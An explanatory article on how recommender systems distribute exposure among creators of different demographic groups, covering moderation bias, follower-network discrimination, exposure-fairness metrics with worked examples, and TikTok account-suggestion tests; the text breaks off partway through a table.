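# Exposure fairness for content creators across demographic groups on video and recommendation platforms

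## How feeds distribute exposure and what fairness to creators means

Recommender systems pick and order what people see on services such as TikTok, YouTube and Spotify. Research on exposure fairness studies how these systems divide attention among the creators of the videos, songs and posts. Exposure is the expected attention an item gets from being shown. Researchers estimate it from impressions (the number of times the item appeared on a screen) or from the item's position in a list. An exposure disparity exists when creators of one ethnicity, skin tone or gender get more exposure than others. Whether the disparity is unfair and what causes it are separate questions.

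Professional creators' earnings depend largely on views and followers, which in turn depend on the recommender, as Jaoua, Pagan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Order of Recommendation Matters*. Brands that pay for sponsored posts also look at reach. In *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences*, Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues (2026), most of them at Amazon Music, write that creators outside the mainstream lose streams and revenue when a system favors items that are already popular. They write that these creators also lose a voice and some of the freedom to make what they like, since creators may start producing whatever the ranking rewards.

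Attention is also scarce. TikTok's users spend nearly an hour a day in the app, according to Masood, Kannan and colleagues (2026) in *Counting How the Seconds Count*, which limits how many videos they can watch. Because a place in the feed that goes to one creator cannot go to another, researchers treat exposure as an allocation problem, as *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness* (2026) points out. Raising one group's share lowers somebody else's, and that may well be another small creator rather than a star. The shares are already very uneven. In the TikTok videos that *A Multimodal Framework for Measuring Creator Communication on Short-Form Video* (2026) analyzes, the median video drew 28,400 plays and the mean was 270,342, because a few went viral. A comparison of group averages can therefore depend on a handful of viral videos.

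### One video, from upload to view

Suppose a Black comedian uploads a sketch performed in African American English, a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary. TikTok's introduction to its For You feed, the app's main stream of recommended videos, lists signals the feed uses. The list, which TikTok calls non-exhaustive, does not include the creator's race or gender. Her background could still affect every stage of the sketch's distribution, and so how many people see it.

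Moderation happens before a feed distributes a video. TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), a filing to the state's attorney general, describes automated tools that check each upload before it appears, using keywords, images, titles, descriptions and audio. The company has begun to use large language models for some of this work. The tools remove clear violations and pass doubtful cases to human moderators. TikTok can also leave a video up but keep it out of the For You feed. This can happen to content related to hate speech, sexual suggestiveness or body exposure, among other categories, and a creator with few followers can lose most of their potential audience as a result. TikTok says creators can appeal such a decision.

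*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews evidence that mistakes at this stage fall unevenly. Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that models trained on widely used hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. Annotators who were told a tweet's likely dialect were less likely to call it offensive, so part of the error came from the people who labeled the training data. Röttger and colleagues (2021) gave four models sentences in which a slur expresses solidarity or affection, and the models classified only about 18 to 40 percent of them correctly. Newer systems have not solved the problem. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems, two of them current multilingual models built for moderation, in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language,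 the system was worse than a native speaker at telling harmful messages from harmless look-alikes. They tested no commercial service, and the evidence concerns written text. It explains how a filter could wrongly flag the comedian's caption or transcript, but not how often TikTok's filters do so.

Dialect works here as a proxy, a feature that carries information about group membership. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) notes that, in harmful-content detection generally, the disproportionate flags appear even when the text doesn't state anyone's race. Location, topic, music and hashtags can also act as proxies. Even after a video passes the check, TikTok's systems may send it back to human moderators for a second review if it gets many views.

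The system then retrieves a set of candidates for each viewer from the eligible videos. One of TikTok's rules ensures that feeds include creators from the viewer's region. X's For You feed draws candidates from accounts the viewer follows and from posts elsewhere that a machine-learning model retrieves, according to its published code (X, 2026). Where followed accounts supply candidates, an unequal follower network leads to unequal exposure before the system scores anything.

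Field experiments suggest that those networks start out unequal. *Racial Minorities Face Discrimination From Across the Political Spectrum* reports an experiment in which accounts that differed in race and politics followed 5,951 Twitter users. Whatever their own politics, the users were less likely to follow the Black accounts back. In *Discrimination in the Formation of Academic Networks*, Ajzenman, Ferman and Sant'Anna (2025) followed academic economists from 80 fictitious PhD student accounts, and the follow-back rate was 12 percent higher for White students than for Black ones. On LinkedIn, Evsyukova, Rusche and Mill (2024) varied only the profile photo in *LinkedOut?* and found that users were 13 percent less likely to accept a connection request from a Black profile. Kellogg Insight's *Why That “Follow-Back” on Social Media Is Not Guaranteed* reports that the Twitter researchers point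 to how quick and mostly private these decisions are.

All of these accounts belonged to strangers asking for a connection rather than creators with work to show, so the percentages do not apply directly to the comedian. Followers also matter less on TikTok, where the feed shows videos to many people who don't follow the creator. Still, people as well as software influence who gets discovered. Bluesky, a microblogging platform, lets users assemble "starter packs" of accounts for newcomers to follow. Balduf and colleagues, cited in Adleyba and Varol's *Who Belongs Together?* (2026), found that these packs accounted for up to 43 percent of daily follows at their peak and that inclusion raised an account's follower count. Adleyba and Varol found that curators tended to pick accounts that post about the same things as they do. How closely curators resembled their picks demographically varied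 with the attribute and the topic.

The system then estimates how likely the viewer is to like, share, comment on, finish or skip each candidate video, and combines these estimates into one score per video. TikTok's inputs include the video's hashtags, soundtrack, length and region, and its author's language setting. None of these inputs is an ethnic label, but together they can come close to identifying an ethnic group. Removing the inputs that engineers chose by hand does not solve this problem. X removed "every single hand-engineered feature" from its system, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, and its model now learns relevance from users' likes, replies and shares. If viewers have tended to pass over videos like the comedian's, such a model can learn that pattern without any field for race.

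Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) set out the mechanism in *Automating Automaticity*. In their model, the probability that a viewer engages with a post is

logistic(u × (1 − b × g))

where u is the value of the post to the viewer, g is 1 if the author belongs to another group and 0 if not, and b is the viewer's bias, which is larger in snap decisions than in considered ones. The ranking system never observes u. It observes clicks, and for a new post it has to rely on the average click rate of similar posts. A penalty that some viewers applied to some posts can thus spread to every post of that kind, including in the feeds of viewers who have no such bias. Averaging also removes the random variation that, in actual choices, often lets a post from the other group come out ahead.

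Sorting by score can widen the gap again. If the system expects 5.0 percent of viewers to like one video and 4.9 percent to like another, it ranks the first above the second every time, though viewers barely prefer it. TikTok then replaces some top-ranked videos that are too similar, such as those that share a sound, and applies further rules. This might help unusual material, but it might also leave creators from one community who all use the same popular sound competing for a single place. TikTok's description is too general to tell which effect is larger.

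Finally, viewers react, and their reactions become data for later rounds. A single swipe has little effect. Masood and colleagues watched 68 people use TikTok, collected donated viewing histories covering more than 2.65 million videos, and found that recommendations did not reflect what a user had only just done. Across many viewers, however, past engagement brings exposure, which brings more engagement, a loop known as popularity feedback. Position adds to this loop because people read a list from the top, so a low-ranked post has fewer chances to attract engagement. Agan and colleagues call this a "double penalty" and offer suggestive evidence for it.

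Agan and colleagues' main evidence comes from Facebook. In video interviews, 662 US users shared their screens while interviewers recorded the first 60 posts in each News Feed and each poster's apparent race. The users rated how much they wanted to see each post. At equal ratings, posts by friends of the user's own race ranked 1.19 places higher, even though the ratings showed no preference for the user's own group. Among 200 users in India, the equivalent gap by religion was 1.11 places. The team also recorded friend suggestions for 436 of the US users and found no detectable gap, and the data rule out one larger than about a fifth of a place. They attribute the difference between posts and friend suggestions to speed, since people scroll past posts without thinking but choose friends with some care. That fits their theory, though they acknowledge that the two algorithms differ in other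 ways too. A preference for one's own group helps a Black creator among Black viewers and hurts among White ones, so the net effect is likely to be a loss on a platform where most viewers are White.

### Fair to whom, and by what standard

Creator-side fairness, also called "provider" or "item" fairness in the technical literature, is fairness to the people whose items a system recommends. Viewer-side fairness concerns the people who receive the recommendations, for instance whether the system serves women's tastes as accurately as men's. The two can conflict. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) gives the example of recommending niche films to a general audience. This raises the films' exposure, which is fairer to them if exposure is the only test, but leaves many viewers less satisfied.

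Two standards of fairness to creators are in common use. Equal exposure gives groups the same average exposure per item, or exposure in line with a stated population share. Merit-based exposure makes attention proportional to an item's relevance or quality. The merit-based standard seems easier to defend, since few people think a dull video deserves the audience of a good one, but it requires a measure of merit that viewers' prejudice has not already shaped. Predicted engagement, the measure platforms have at hand, fails that condition wherever viewers are biased. Equal exposure doesn't require a measure of merit, but it ignores real differences in what people want to watch.

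It also matters whether the identity at issue belongs to the creator or to the people shown. A White photographer may post portraits of Black couples, and a Black chef may film only hands and a pan. *Race Discrimination in Internet Advertising* (Sehgal and Svirsky, 2024) reports an experiment with 24 Instagram ads for wedding photographers in the United States. Each set of four ads used the same account name and caption, and only the picture changed. Overall, 18.4 percent of viewers liked the full-length photos with lighter-skinned models and 18.3 percent liked those with darker-skinned models. In close-ups, where skin filled more of the frame, the figures were 30.8 and 24.1 percent. The experiment is good evidence of how viewers respond to the people in a picture, but it provides little evidence of how they would treat a darker-skinned account owner who stays off screen. It also used paid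 ads, which reach people by a different route from ordinary posts.

### Disparity, discrimination and three explanations

A disparity is a difference in outcomes, while discrimination means that people fare worse because of the group they belong to. The same gap in views can exist with or without discrimination. This distinction also applies to political content. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran 323 experiments with controlled fake accounts for *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*. Yasir Zaki, one of the researchers, said in PsyPost's *TikTok disproportionately served anti-Democratic videos during the 2024 election, study finds* that the work "documents a pattern in outcomes, not intent". The skew may have arisen because political creators on the two sides uploaded different kinds of video.

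There are three broad explanations for gaps between demographic groups of creators, which the sections below test against cases. One is that the platform treats groups differently. This can happen without any intent or rule about race, for example when a filter misreads one dialect more often than another. The clearest evidence would come from changing the signal of group membership while keeping the content and audience the same, but outsiders can rarely do this.

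Another explanation is that the platform passes on or amplifies viewers' behavior. Sehgal and Svirsky tested a Meta tool that shifts an advertiser's budget toward the ads that do best. With the tool off, spending was nearly equal, at $124.52 for lighter-skinned models and $124.40 for darker-skinned ones. With it on, spending was $159.43 for lighter-skinned models and $89.70 for darker-skinned ones. This looks like a neutral tool amplifying viewers' taste, but the test was exploratory, and the tool also favored full-length photos, which drew fewer likes, for reasons the researchers could not explain. Even in an experiment, it is hard to separate the effects of viewers' behavior from those of the platform. Meta showed the ads to different audiences, and women made up 39 percent of viewers for the lighter-skinned close-ups and 53 percent for the darker-skinned ones. Adjusting for age and gender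 reduced the penalty only from 6.4 to 5.6 percentage points, but the adjustment could not include race because Meta does not tell advertisers viewers' race.

Groups may also get different exposure because they post different things for different audiences. A channel in a language with few speakers has a smaller possible audience however fair the ranking is. Audiences can differ even within one subject. *The Gender Gap in Science Communication on TikTok and YouTube* (2025) found that the gender of a science communicator was linked to the gender of the people commenting on YouTube, but hardly at all on TikTok. To allow for such differences, researchers have to record topic separately from identity, as Weißmann, Philipp and colleagues (2025) did for 3,695 German-speaking YouTube channels in *Clicks, comments, consequences*, a study of hostile comments. But comparing only channels on the same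 topic can hide part of the problem, because some creators may have dropped a subject after the feed rarely showed their posts about it.

More than one of these explanations can be true at once. A filter may misread the comedian's caption, some viewers may swipe past when they see her face, and viewers in Ohio may not get the joke about Atlanta landlords. Each problem calls for a different response. The platform can repair the filter and give less weight to snap reactions, but it hardly owes her an audience in Ohio. The law is less settled. Sehgal and Svirsky concluded that it was "far from clear" whether Meta had done anything illegal by running a neutral tool that magnified its users' bias.

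## How exposure disparity is measured

Testing any of these explanations requires measuring the gap, and two reasonable measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same feed. Suppose a feed ranks six videos, each by a different creator. Each video's relevance is the probability that a given kind of viewer wants it. Group A's creators hold ranks 1 to 3, with relevance of 0.82, 0.81 and 0.80, and group B's hold ranks 4 to 6, with 0.79, 0.78 and 0.77. *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) uses a nearly identical example with six job applicants, three men followed by three women.

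### Turning a rank into exposure

Outsiders often know the order of a list but not how many people looked at each item. They then give every rank a weight that stands for the attention it usually gets. The most common choice is

exposure at rank r = 1 / log2(1 + r)

which comes to 1 at the top, then 0.63, 0.50, 0.43, 0.39 and 0.36. Adding these weights over all the lists in which a video appears gives its total exposure. Schumacher, Sikdar and colleagues (2022), in *Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings*, adopt this curve because it falls smoothly and has convenient mathematical properties. That makes it a convention. Nobody derived it from the habits of TikTok's or YouTube's viewers.

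Other curves give very different results. *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* (Diaz, Mitra and colleagues, 2020) uses one in which a viewer moves on from each item to the next with a fixed probability, called patience. Exposure at rank r is then patience to the power r − 1. In the six-video list, the ratio of group B's exposure to group A's is patience cubed. That is 0.73 for a patience of 0.9 and 0.125 for 0.5, the value Diaz and colleagues used in their experiments, compared with 0.55 under the logarithmic curve. The *Overview of the TREC 2020 Fair Ranking Track* (2021), from a shared test for search engines, adds the chance that a reader stops after finding something good, so a strong item at the top reduces the exposure of everything below it.

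All these curves assume that attention depends only on an item's position, or on its position and relevance. But research cited in *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) found that items that stand out visually draw more attention than their position predicts.

Platforms can count impressions instead. Yu and Saint-Jacques (2022) studied LinkedIn while they worked there. Their paper, *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace*, does not count an impression for a recommended person if the viewer never scrolled down to them. Suppose 1,000 people open the six-video list, and all of them see the first four videos but only half see the last two. Group A's videos average 1,000 impressions and group B's average 667, a ratio of 0.67. If everyone had scrolled to the end, the ratio would have been 1.

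Logged impressions are the better choice when researchers have them, especially for full-screen feeds, where viewers see one video at a time. Position weights suit audits that can record only the order of results, and offline tests of algorithms that have never served real viewers. Neither method measures attention or what creators earn. A video that someone skips after half a second still counts as an impression. *Beyond Exposure* (2026) treats exposure as a stand-in for what creators gain and proposes a measure based on income, which need not rise with exposure.

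### Shares, equal exposure and merit-based exposure

The simplest group measure is a share of the top places:

share of group G in the top k = number of G's items in the top k / k

Group B has none of the top three places, a quarter of the top four and half of the top six. The result depends heavily on k and ignores order within the top k. This measure makes most sense where the interface fixes k, as in a panel with room for three suggested accounts.

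Equal exposure uses every position. The group's mean exposure is

E(G) = sum of the exposure of G's items / number of items in G

and the standard requires E(A) = E(B). In the example, E(A) is (1 + 0.631 + 0.5) / 3, or 0.710, and E(B) is 0.391. The ratio is 0.55, so group B's videos get 45 percent less exposure, though their mean relevance is less than 4 percent lower (0.78 against 0.81). Singh and Joachims put the women's loss in their version at 30 percent, but their own formula also gives 45.

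Sorting by score produces this gap. Do and Usunier (2023), in *Fair allocation of exposure in recommender systems*, call this a "winner-take-all" effect, in which some groups of creators can capture all the exposure with only slightly higher scores. This happens even without a rule about groups if one group's scores are bunched just below the other's.

Merit-based exposure, in Singh and Joachims's version for groups, requires

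E(A) / U(A) = E(B) / U(B)

where U is the group's mean relevance. Group A gets 0.877 units of exposure per unit of relevance and group B gets 0.502, a ratio of 0.57. Allowing for relevance has therefore moved the figure only from 0.55 to 0.57, and relevance accounts for very little of the gap. Full compliance would give group B about 96 percent of group A's exposure. *Beyond Exposure* calls proportionality to relevance the most common fairness measure for ranking algorithms online. Singh and Joachims call the ratio a "disparate treatment ratio". They have a companion measure, the "disparate impact ratio", which replaces exposure with expected clicks (exposure times relevance) and comes to 0.55 here. Readers may also meet these measures under other names, because later researchers thought the legal terms misleading.

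In the example, the two standards require almost the same thing. They differ more when the groups differ more in relevance. Singh and Joachims calculated that equal exposure would lower their applicant list's score on a standard measure of ranking usefulness from 3.8193 to 3.8031, or less than half a percent. They then imagined that the last three applicants had relevance of 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. Equal exposure would still require the same mixture, so roughly every second result would be an applicant almost no employer wanted. The case for equal exposure is therefore strongest where the candidates are about equally good, or where nobody trusts the relevance scores.

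Another weakness of proportionality is that it needs a relevance scale with a meaningful zero. Subtracting 0.7 from all six scores preserves their order and the distances between them, but lowers mean relevance to 0.11 for group A and 0.08 for group B. Group B would then merit only 73 percent of group A's exposure instead of 96 percent. A probability of liking a video has a natural zero, but a ranking model's raw score may not, and a researcher who uses such scores in the formula can get almost any answer.

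### Exposure over many sessions

No fixed list can satisfy either standard in the example, because attention falls much faster from rank to rank than relevance does. Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, propose to judge a series of rankings instead. Each creator should accumulate attention in proportion to accumulated relevance, and a creator who gets too little in one ranking can get more in a later one. Their measure of unfairness is

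sum over creators of | total attention − total relevance |

with both quantities on a common scale. If attention and relevance are each expressed as shares of the session's total, the fixed six-video list has an unfairness of 0.30 per session. The sum keeps growing, to about 30 after 100 sessions, unless the system compensates. The measure works at the level of individuals. Creators who each receive attention in proportion to relevance will also do so as groups, but two groups can be in balance while individuals within them are not.

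Diaz and colleagues start from a system that chooses its order at random from some distribution. An item's expected exposure is

sum over possible orders of (probability of the order × exposure at the item's rank in it)

One measure of exposure disparity is based on the principle that two items of the same relevance grade should have the same expected exposure. It compares the real system with an ideal one that always puts higher grades above lower ones and shuffles the items within each grade. The loss is the sum of squared differences between each item's real and ideal exposure.

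The platform can instead alternate which group comes first. Group A's three videos lead in odd sessions and group B's lead in even sessions, while the order within each group never changes. The table compares this with the fixed list and with a complete shuffle of all six videos in every session. All three cases use the logarithmic weights, and the expected-exposure loss assumes that all six videos have the same relevance grade.

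| Measure | A always first | Groups alternate | Complete shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group B's average share of the top 3 | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Mean exposure, B ÷ A | 0.55 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Exposure per unit of relevance, B ÷ A | 0.57 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| Accumulated unfairness per session | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Expected-exposure loss | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Gini index across the six creators | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0 |

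Alternating which group is ranked first removes the exposure gap between groups but leaves much of the gap between individual creators. The first creator in each group still gets about 1.7 times the exposure of the third. By the merit-based standard, group B gets slightly too much exposure, because it receives the same amount as group A for slightly lower relevance. Putting group A first in 53 percent of sessions would meet that standard almost exactly.

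Some measures would show no improvement. Schumacher and colleagues describe measures that compare a group's share of the top 10, top 20 and so on with its share of the whole list, then add up the absolute differences. An absolute difference is the same whichever group is behind, so in the six-video example, the lists led by group A and group B get the same bad score, and averaging the two scores doesn't change it. To find out whether a feed evens out over time, a researcher has to add up each group's exposure across sessions before comparing the groups.

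The result of the expected-exposure measure depends just as much on how relevance scores are grouped into grades, including whether 0.79 and 0.80 count as the same grade. If each of the six scores is a separate grade, the fixed order is the only ideal one, so a system that uses it has zero loss despite a 45 percent gap in exposure.

Researchers also disagree about whether exposure in one session can make up for a shortfall in another. Biega and colleagues let attention accumulate across different searches or users. Diaz and colleagues object that a system could then make up a creator's shortfall by showing the work to people with no interest in it, so they measure exposure separately for each request. A video app, for example, could make up for a comedian's lost comedy viewers by showing the videos to people who came for car repairs. Measuring each request separately avoids this but requires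 many repeated lists for the same kind of viewer, which an outside auditor may struggle to collect. Diaz and colleagues also split their loss into a part for how unevenly the system spreads exposure and a part for how much exposure goes to relevant items. An evenness score should never be reported alone, because a random shuffle of an entire catalogue gets the best score but is useless to viewers.

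### Inequality among all creators

Many technical papers leave out demographic groups and ask how concentrated exposure is. The usual tool is the Gini index, familiar from income statistics:

G = sum over all pairs (i, j) of | x_i − x_j | / (2 × n² × mean of x)

where x_i is creator i's exposure, n is the number of creators, and the sum counts each pair in both directions. The index is 0 when everyone has the same exposure and approaches 1 when a single creator among many has it all. *Post-hoc Provider Fairness Adaptation via Hierarchical Exposure Alignment* (2026) reports it alongside two related statistics, entropy and the coefficient of variation, as its measures of fairness to providers.

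The Gini index does not take creators' ethnicity or gender into account. Suppose that in each of two groups, one creator gets 10,000 impressions and two get 100. The group averages are identical, yet the Gini index is 0.65. If instead every creator in group A gets 1,200 impressions and every creator in group B gets 800, the index is only 0.10, though group B gets a third less exposure. A platform could therefore lower its Gini index by moving exposure from the most-viewed creators to mid-sized creators of the same ethnicity, while the gap between ethnic groups stayed the same or even grew.

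A related family of measures, the generalized entropy indices, can connect the two questions, as *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness* explains. One member is the Theil index:

T = average over creators of (x_i / mean) × ln(x_i / mean)

The index T splits exactly into inequality between groups and inequality within them. To find the part between groups, researchers replace each creator's exposure with the group's average and recalculate the index. For the fixed six-video list, T is 0.071, of which 0.043, or about 60 percent, lies between the groups. When the groups alternate, the part between them falls to zero and all the remaining inequality is within them. The split is arithmetic and cannot identify causes, so it would not distinguish whether moderation, viewers or subject matter had produced a large component between ethnic groups.

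The family also has a setting, α, that controls which creators count most. Low values emphasize creators with almost no exposure, and high values emphasize those with the most. Do and Usunier point out that one more view means more to a creator with ten views than to one with 10 million, which is an argument for emphasizing the least exposed. But at α = 0, the lowest setting in *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness*, the result becomes unstable if anyone has zero exposure, because the formula takes a logarithm of exposure. Researchers add a tiny amount to avoid this, and the size of that amount can change which system looks fairer. Zero exposure is common. In one test on data from the games store Steam, a standard recommender left more than half of the publishers with none.

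### The choice of baseline

In the six-video list, group B gets 35.5 percent of the exposure. That figure can show a disparity only when it is compared with another number. Attention-weighted rank fairness, one of the measures that Schumacher and colleagues cover, compares a group's share of exposure with its share of a population that the researcher chooses. The following example uses invented population shares and assumes that group B also gets 35.5 percent of the exposure across a whole platform.

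| Baseline | Group B's share of it | Exposure share ÷ baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Videos eligible for the list | 50% | 0.71 |
| Uploads | 36% | 0.99 |
| Active creators | 40% | 0.89 |
| Users | 45% | 0.79 |
| General population | 30% | 1.18 |

Depending on how disparity is measured, the same feed can correctly be calculated to give group B 29 percent less exposure than its proportionate share, almost exactly that share, or 18 percent more.

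Comparing exposure with the videos eligible for a list isolates the ranking step and misses disparities introduced earlier. If a moderation filter had already removed half of group B's videos, the baseline would exclude them too, and the ranking could look even. Schumacher and colleagues stress that a group's share of retrieved candidates may differ strongly from its share of the full population. Using uploads as the baseline includes the effects of those earlier stages, provided that the count includes videos the platform blocked, but it also gives more weight to groups that post often. If low reach discourages creators from posting, their group's baseline shrinks, and the measured gap can close because some of them gave up.

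Active creators are a better baseline for claims about people's livelihoods, since each person counts once however much they post. The threshold for "active" needs care because this baseline also leaves out creators who have quit. Comparing creators with users shows whether each group is as visible among creators as it is in the audience. A gap on that basis may come from the feed, but also from differences in money, spare time, harassment or interest in making videos. The general population is the broadest baseline, but gaps measured against it are the hardest to attribute to the feed, and a global platform has no obvious population to use. A population outside the platform does suit some purposes. Singh and Joachims give the example of an image search for "CEO", where a user may take the results as a sample of who runs companies. The natural baseline there is the actual share of women among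 chief executives rather than among all adults.

In *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics*, Raj and Ekstrand (2020) tested book recommenders on data from the review site Goodreads, with women authors as the protected group. Only about 8 percent of the 2.36 million books in the data were by women. They calculated attention-weighted fairness against two targets, the makeup of the data and equal representation. A recommender that gave women 25 percent of exposure would be far above the first target and far below the second.

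Eligible videos are the most defensible baseline for a claim about a ranking algorithm. Comparing against uploads as well captures what happened before ranking. Claims about unequal opportunity need creators or users as the baseline. All of these baselines require knowing who belongs to which group, which many datasets don't record. Raj and Ekstrand note that researchers can exclude creators whose group is unknown or treat them as a separate group. Inferring race from names or photos introduces a different kind of error.

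### When relevance carries the bias

Merit-based measures divide exposure by relevance. The main objection to them is that when relevance is estimated from engagement that prejudice or past neglect has already lowered, they can make the disparity they were meant to detect look fair.

Suppose an analyst estimates relevance in the six-video list from the average number of clicks per video, without correcting for position. Clicks equal exposure times relevance, so group A's videos average 0.58 clicks per session and group B's average 0.31, which makes group B look only 53 percent as relevant as group A. Since group B gets 55 percent as much exposure, the merit-based ratio comes out at 1.04 instead of the true 0.57, and the analyst wrongly concludes that group B gets slightly more exposure than it deserves.

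Even after correction for position, relevance estimates can reflect viewers' prejudice. Suppose the two groups' videos are equally good, but 3.7 percent of viewers never engage with anything by group B. Group B's relevance scores then fall from 0.82, 0.81 and 0.80 to 0.79, 0.78 and 0.77, the figures in the example. Without the prejudice, and with ties broken at random, each group would average 0.551 in exposure. The prejudice therefore reduces group B's exposure by 29 percent and leaves it 45 percent below group A's. Singh and Joachims acknowledge in a footnote that the men's small lead might come from 3 percent of employers being biased, but they set the problem aside. The merit-based standard would still detect most of this loss, since it requires group B to receive 96 percent of group A's exposure. It fails when prejudice is widespread. If half of all viewers refused to engage with group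 B, the standard would accept half of group A's exposure as fair for group B.

Researchers can instead collect relevance judgments from outside the platform. Raters can judge videos without knowing how many views they got, or viewers can say on reflection what they want to see, as in Agan and colleagues' Facebook interviews. This breaks the link between relevance and past exposure. The judgments can still be biased, as the labels on tweets in African American English showed, and it is almost impossible to hide a creator's identity when a video features their face and voice. Raters can also cover only a small part of a large catalogue. According to Raj and Ekstrand, the straightforward way to handle unrated items is to count them as irrelevant, which itself introduces bias.

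If a platform places a few videos at random, differences in their clicks cannot come from position or earlier popularity. Diaz and colleagues describe a line of research in which researchers shuffle results to collect feedback that the ranking has not distorted. Singh and Joachims point to statistical methods that correct ordinary click data for position. But viewers who dislike group B will skip its videos even at rank 1. Detecting this bias requires an experiment that changes the creator's apparent identity while keeping the content fixed, as Sehgal and Svirsky did with wedding-photo ads.

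Yu and Saint-Jacques adapt a test for discrimination that the economist Gary Becker introduced in the 1950s, which lets them avoid measuring merit. If an algorithm gives two people the same score, it predicts the same result for both. When members of one group do better on average than equally scored members of another, the algorithm has underestimated the first group.

Comparing people at the same score is essential because group averages can suggest discrimination where there is none. Yu and Saint-Jacques imagine an employer who hires everyone who scores above 0.6. The same rule applies to both groups, but the hired members of one succeed 75 percent of the time and those of the other 78 percent, because more members of the second group score far above 0.6. Among those just above 0.6, both groups succeed 60 percent of the time.

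Yu and Saint-Jacques applied the test to gender in older versions of two LinkedIn algorithms. People You May Know suggests contacts and predicts a measure that combines invitations, acceptances and later interactions. Women did better on this measure than men with equal scores, so the algorithm had underestimated women. InstaJob notifies members of new job postings. Men did better than women with equal scores, so this algorithm had underestimated men. They estimated that correcting InstaJob's scores would increase successful outcomes by almost 1 percent without sending more notifications. LinkedIn's test for racial bias, described later, applies the same reasoning to people at adjacent ranks.

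The outcome test works well for finding errors that an algorithm adds, but by design it does not detect bias in the users. In the example where 3.7 percent of viewers are prejudiced, a score of 0.79 accurately predicts what viewers will do. Videos with equal scores do equally well in both groups, so the system passes even though group B gets 45 percent less exposure than group A. Yu and Saint-Jacques defend separating algorithmic error from user bias because the two need different remedies. Better scores fix a miscalibrated algorithm, whereas biased recruiters may need a page that draws attention to experience instead of photos. This separation is sensible for assigning responsibility, but passing the test does not show that creators have equal reach.

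The replies therefore address separate questions and work best together. When bias in the relevance scores is likely but can't be corrected, Biega and colleagues suggest falling back on equal attention regardless of relevance. Reporting both standards takes little extra work. If the two figures are close, as with 0.55 and 0.57, biased scores have not hidden much of the gap. If a large gap almost disappears after adjusting for relevance, the next step is to check where the relevance scores came from, because the interpretation depends on their source.

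### How far the measures agree

Which system ranks as fairest often depends on the measure used. Raj and Ekstrand used several measures to rank four book recommenders and several sets of entries in a competition on searching academic papers. Measures that agreed on one dataset often disagreed on another. The disagreement persisted in the published version of the study, *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Results* (2022), and the pair of measures that agreed most consistently was different from the pair in the earlier version.

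In a presentation of their results, Raj and Ekstrand reported that almost all the measures they tested were sensitive to the assumed probability that a reader stops at an item. Ratios were especially fragile because they are infinite or undefined when the group in the denominator has no items in a list, and short lists often contain nobody from a small group. Raj and Ekstrand replaced the plain ratios with smoothed logarithms. They favor attention-weighted rank fairness for a single ranking, partly because it can handle more than two groups and uncertain group membership. They recommend the expected-exposure measures for many rankings.

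Schumacher and colleagues compared measures of group fairness by analysing their mathematical properties instead of testing them on data. They listed thirteen properties that a measure might need, such as having a bounded range and showing which group is disadvantaged, and checked eleven existing measures against them. Most satisfied only a few. The measures did worst on the properties meant for rankings of an entire population, such as all applicants for a job, and better on those meant for a small set drawn from a large catalogue, which is closer to what a video feed does.

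The newest comparison, *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness*, tested eight methods for spreading exposure on three datasets. Four of them re-rank the output of a standard recommender. When the researchers applied these four to one such recommender on beer reviews, with breweries as the providers, one method was fairest when the index emphasized the least exposed breweries, another at a middle setting, and a third when it emphasized the most exposed. On Amazon reviews of video games, one method improved the Gini index from 0.918 to 0.894, but the measure most sensitive to the least exposed brands worsened from 9.5 to 13.2. A company that reported only the Gini index could truthfully claim progress even though, by the other measure, those brands had fallen further behind. The researchers also merged brands and breweries with fewer than ten items into a single provider, including 614 breweries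 in the beer data. On a video platform, this would hide the newcomers and part-time creators who have the least exposure.

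## TikTok: account suggestions, moderation and creators' reports

All of these measures need a record of how often each creator's work appeared. TikTok has not published one broken down by ethnicity, so the evidence about its treatment of Black and other minority creators comes from small tests, leaked documents, interviews and surveys.

### Suggested accounts that look alike

In 2020 Marc Faddoul, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, was looking for disinformation on TikTok when he noticed that the accounts it suggested after he followed someone seemed to belong to people who looked like that person. He tested this with a fresh account that had no link to profiles on other platforms, following various people and comparing the profile pictures. Following Black men brought up more Black men, and following White men with beards brought up more White men with beards, according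 to Vox's *There’s something strange about TikTok recommendations* (2020). Faddoul (2020) wrote in a Twitter thread that the suggestions also matched hair style, age, body type and visible disabilities.

Faddoul called this anecdotal evidence, and the thread includes no count of accounts followed or suggestions received, and no estimate of how many matches would occur by chance. Reporters who repeated the test got mixed results. BuzzFeed News followed a woman who wears a hijab and was shown other women in hijabs, then followed a Black woman and was shown other Black women. Vox's reporters got similar results when they repeated some of Faddoul's searches. When they followed other accounts at random, however, the suggested accounts tended to share an interest, such as Broadway musicals or pets, and often had no physical resemblance to the first account. At least one person who replied to the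 thread could not reproduce the pattern.

TikTok said it couldn't either, and told both outlets that its suggestions came from user behavior: "users who follow account A also follow account B". This method, called collaborative filtering, needs no information about anyone's appearance. If people who follow one hijabi creator tend to follow others, the system will suggest those others to the next person who follows her. Faddoul accepted that this could explain his results, but thought it more likely that TikTok was extracting features from profile pictures. Screenshots can't show which method TikTok used because both would produce the same suggestions. A better test would be to change an account's picture while its followers stayed the same, then check whether the suggestions changed.

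Even if the suggestions sort people by appearance, they may not reduce any group's total exposure. Suppose Black creators make up 20 percent of creators on an app, and every follow triggers ten suggestions. The table shows what happens under different rules.

| Accounts suggested after a follow | Black creators' share of follows | Black creators' share of suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Creators picked at random | 20% | 20% |
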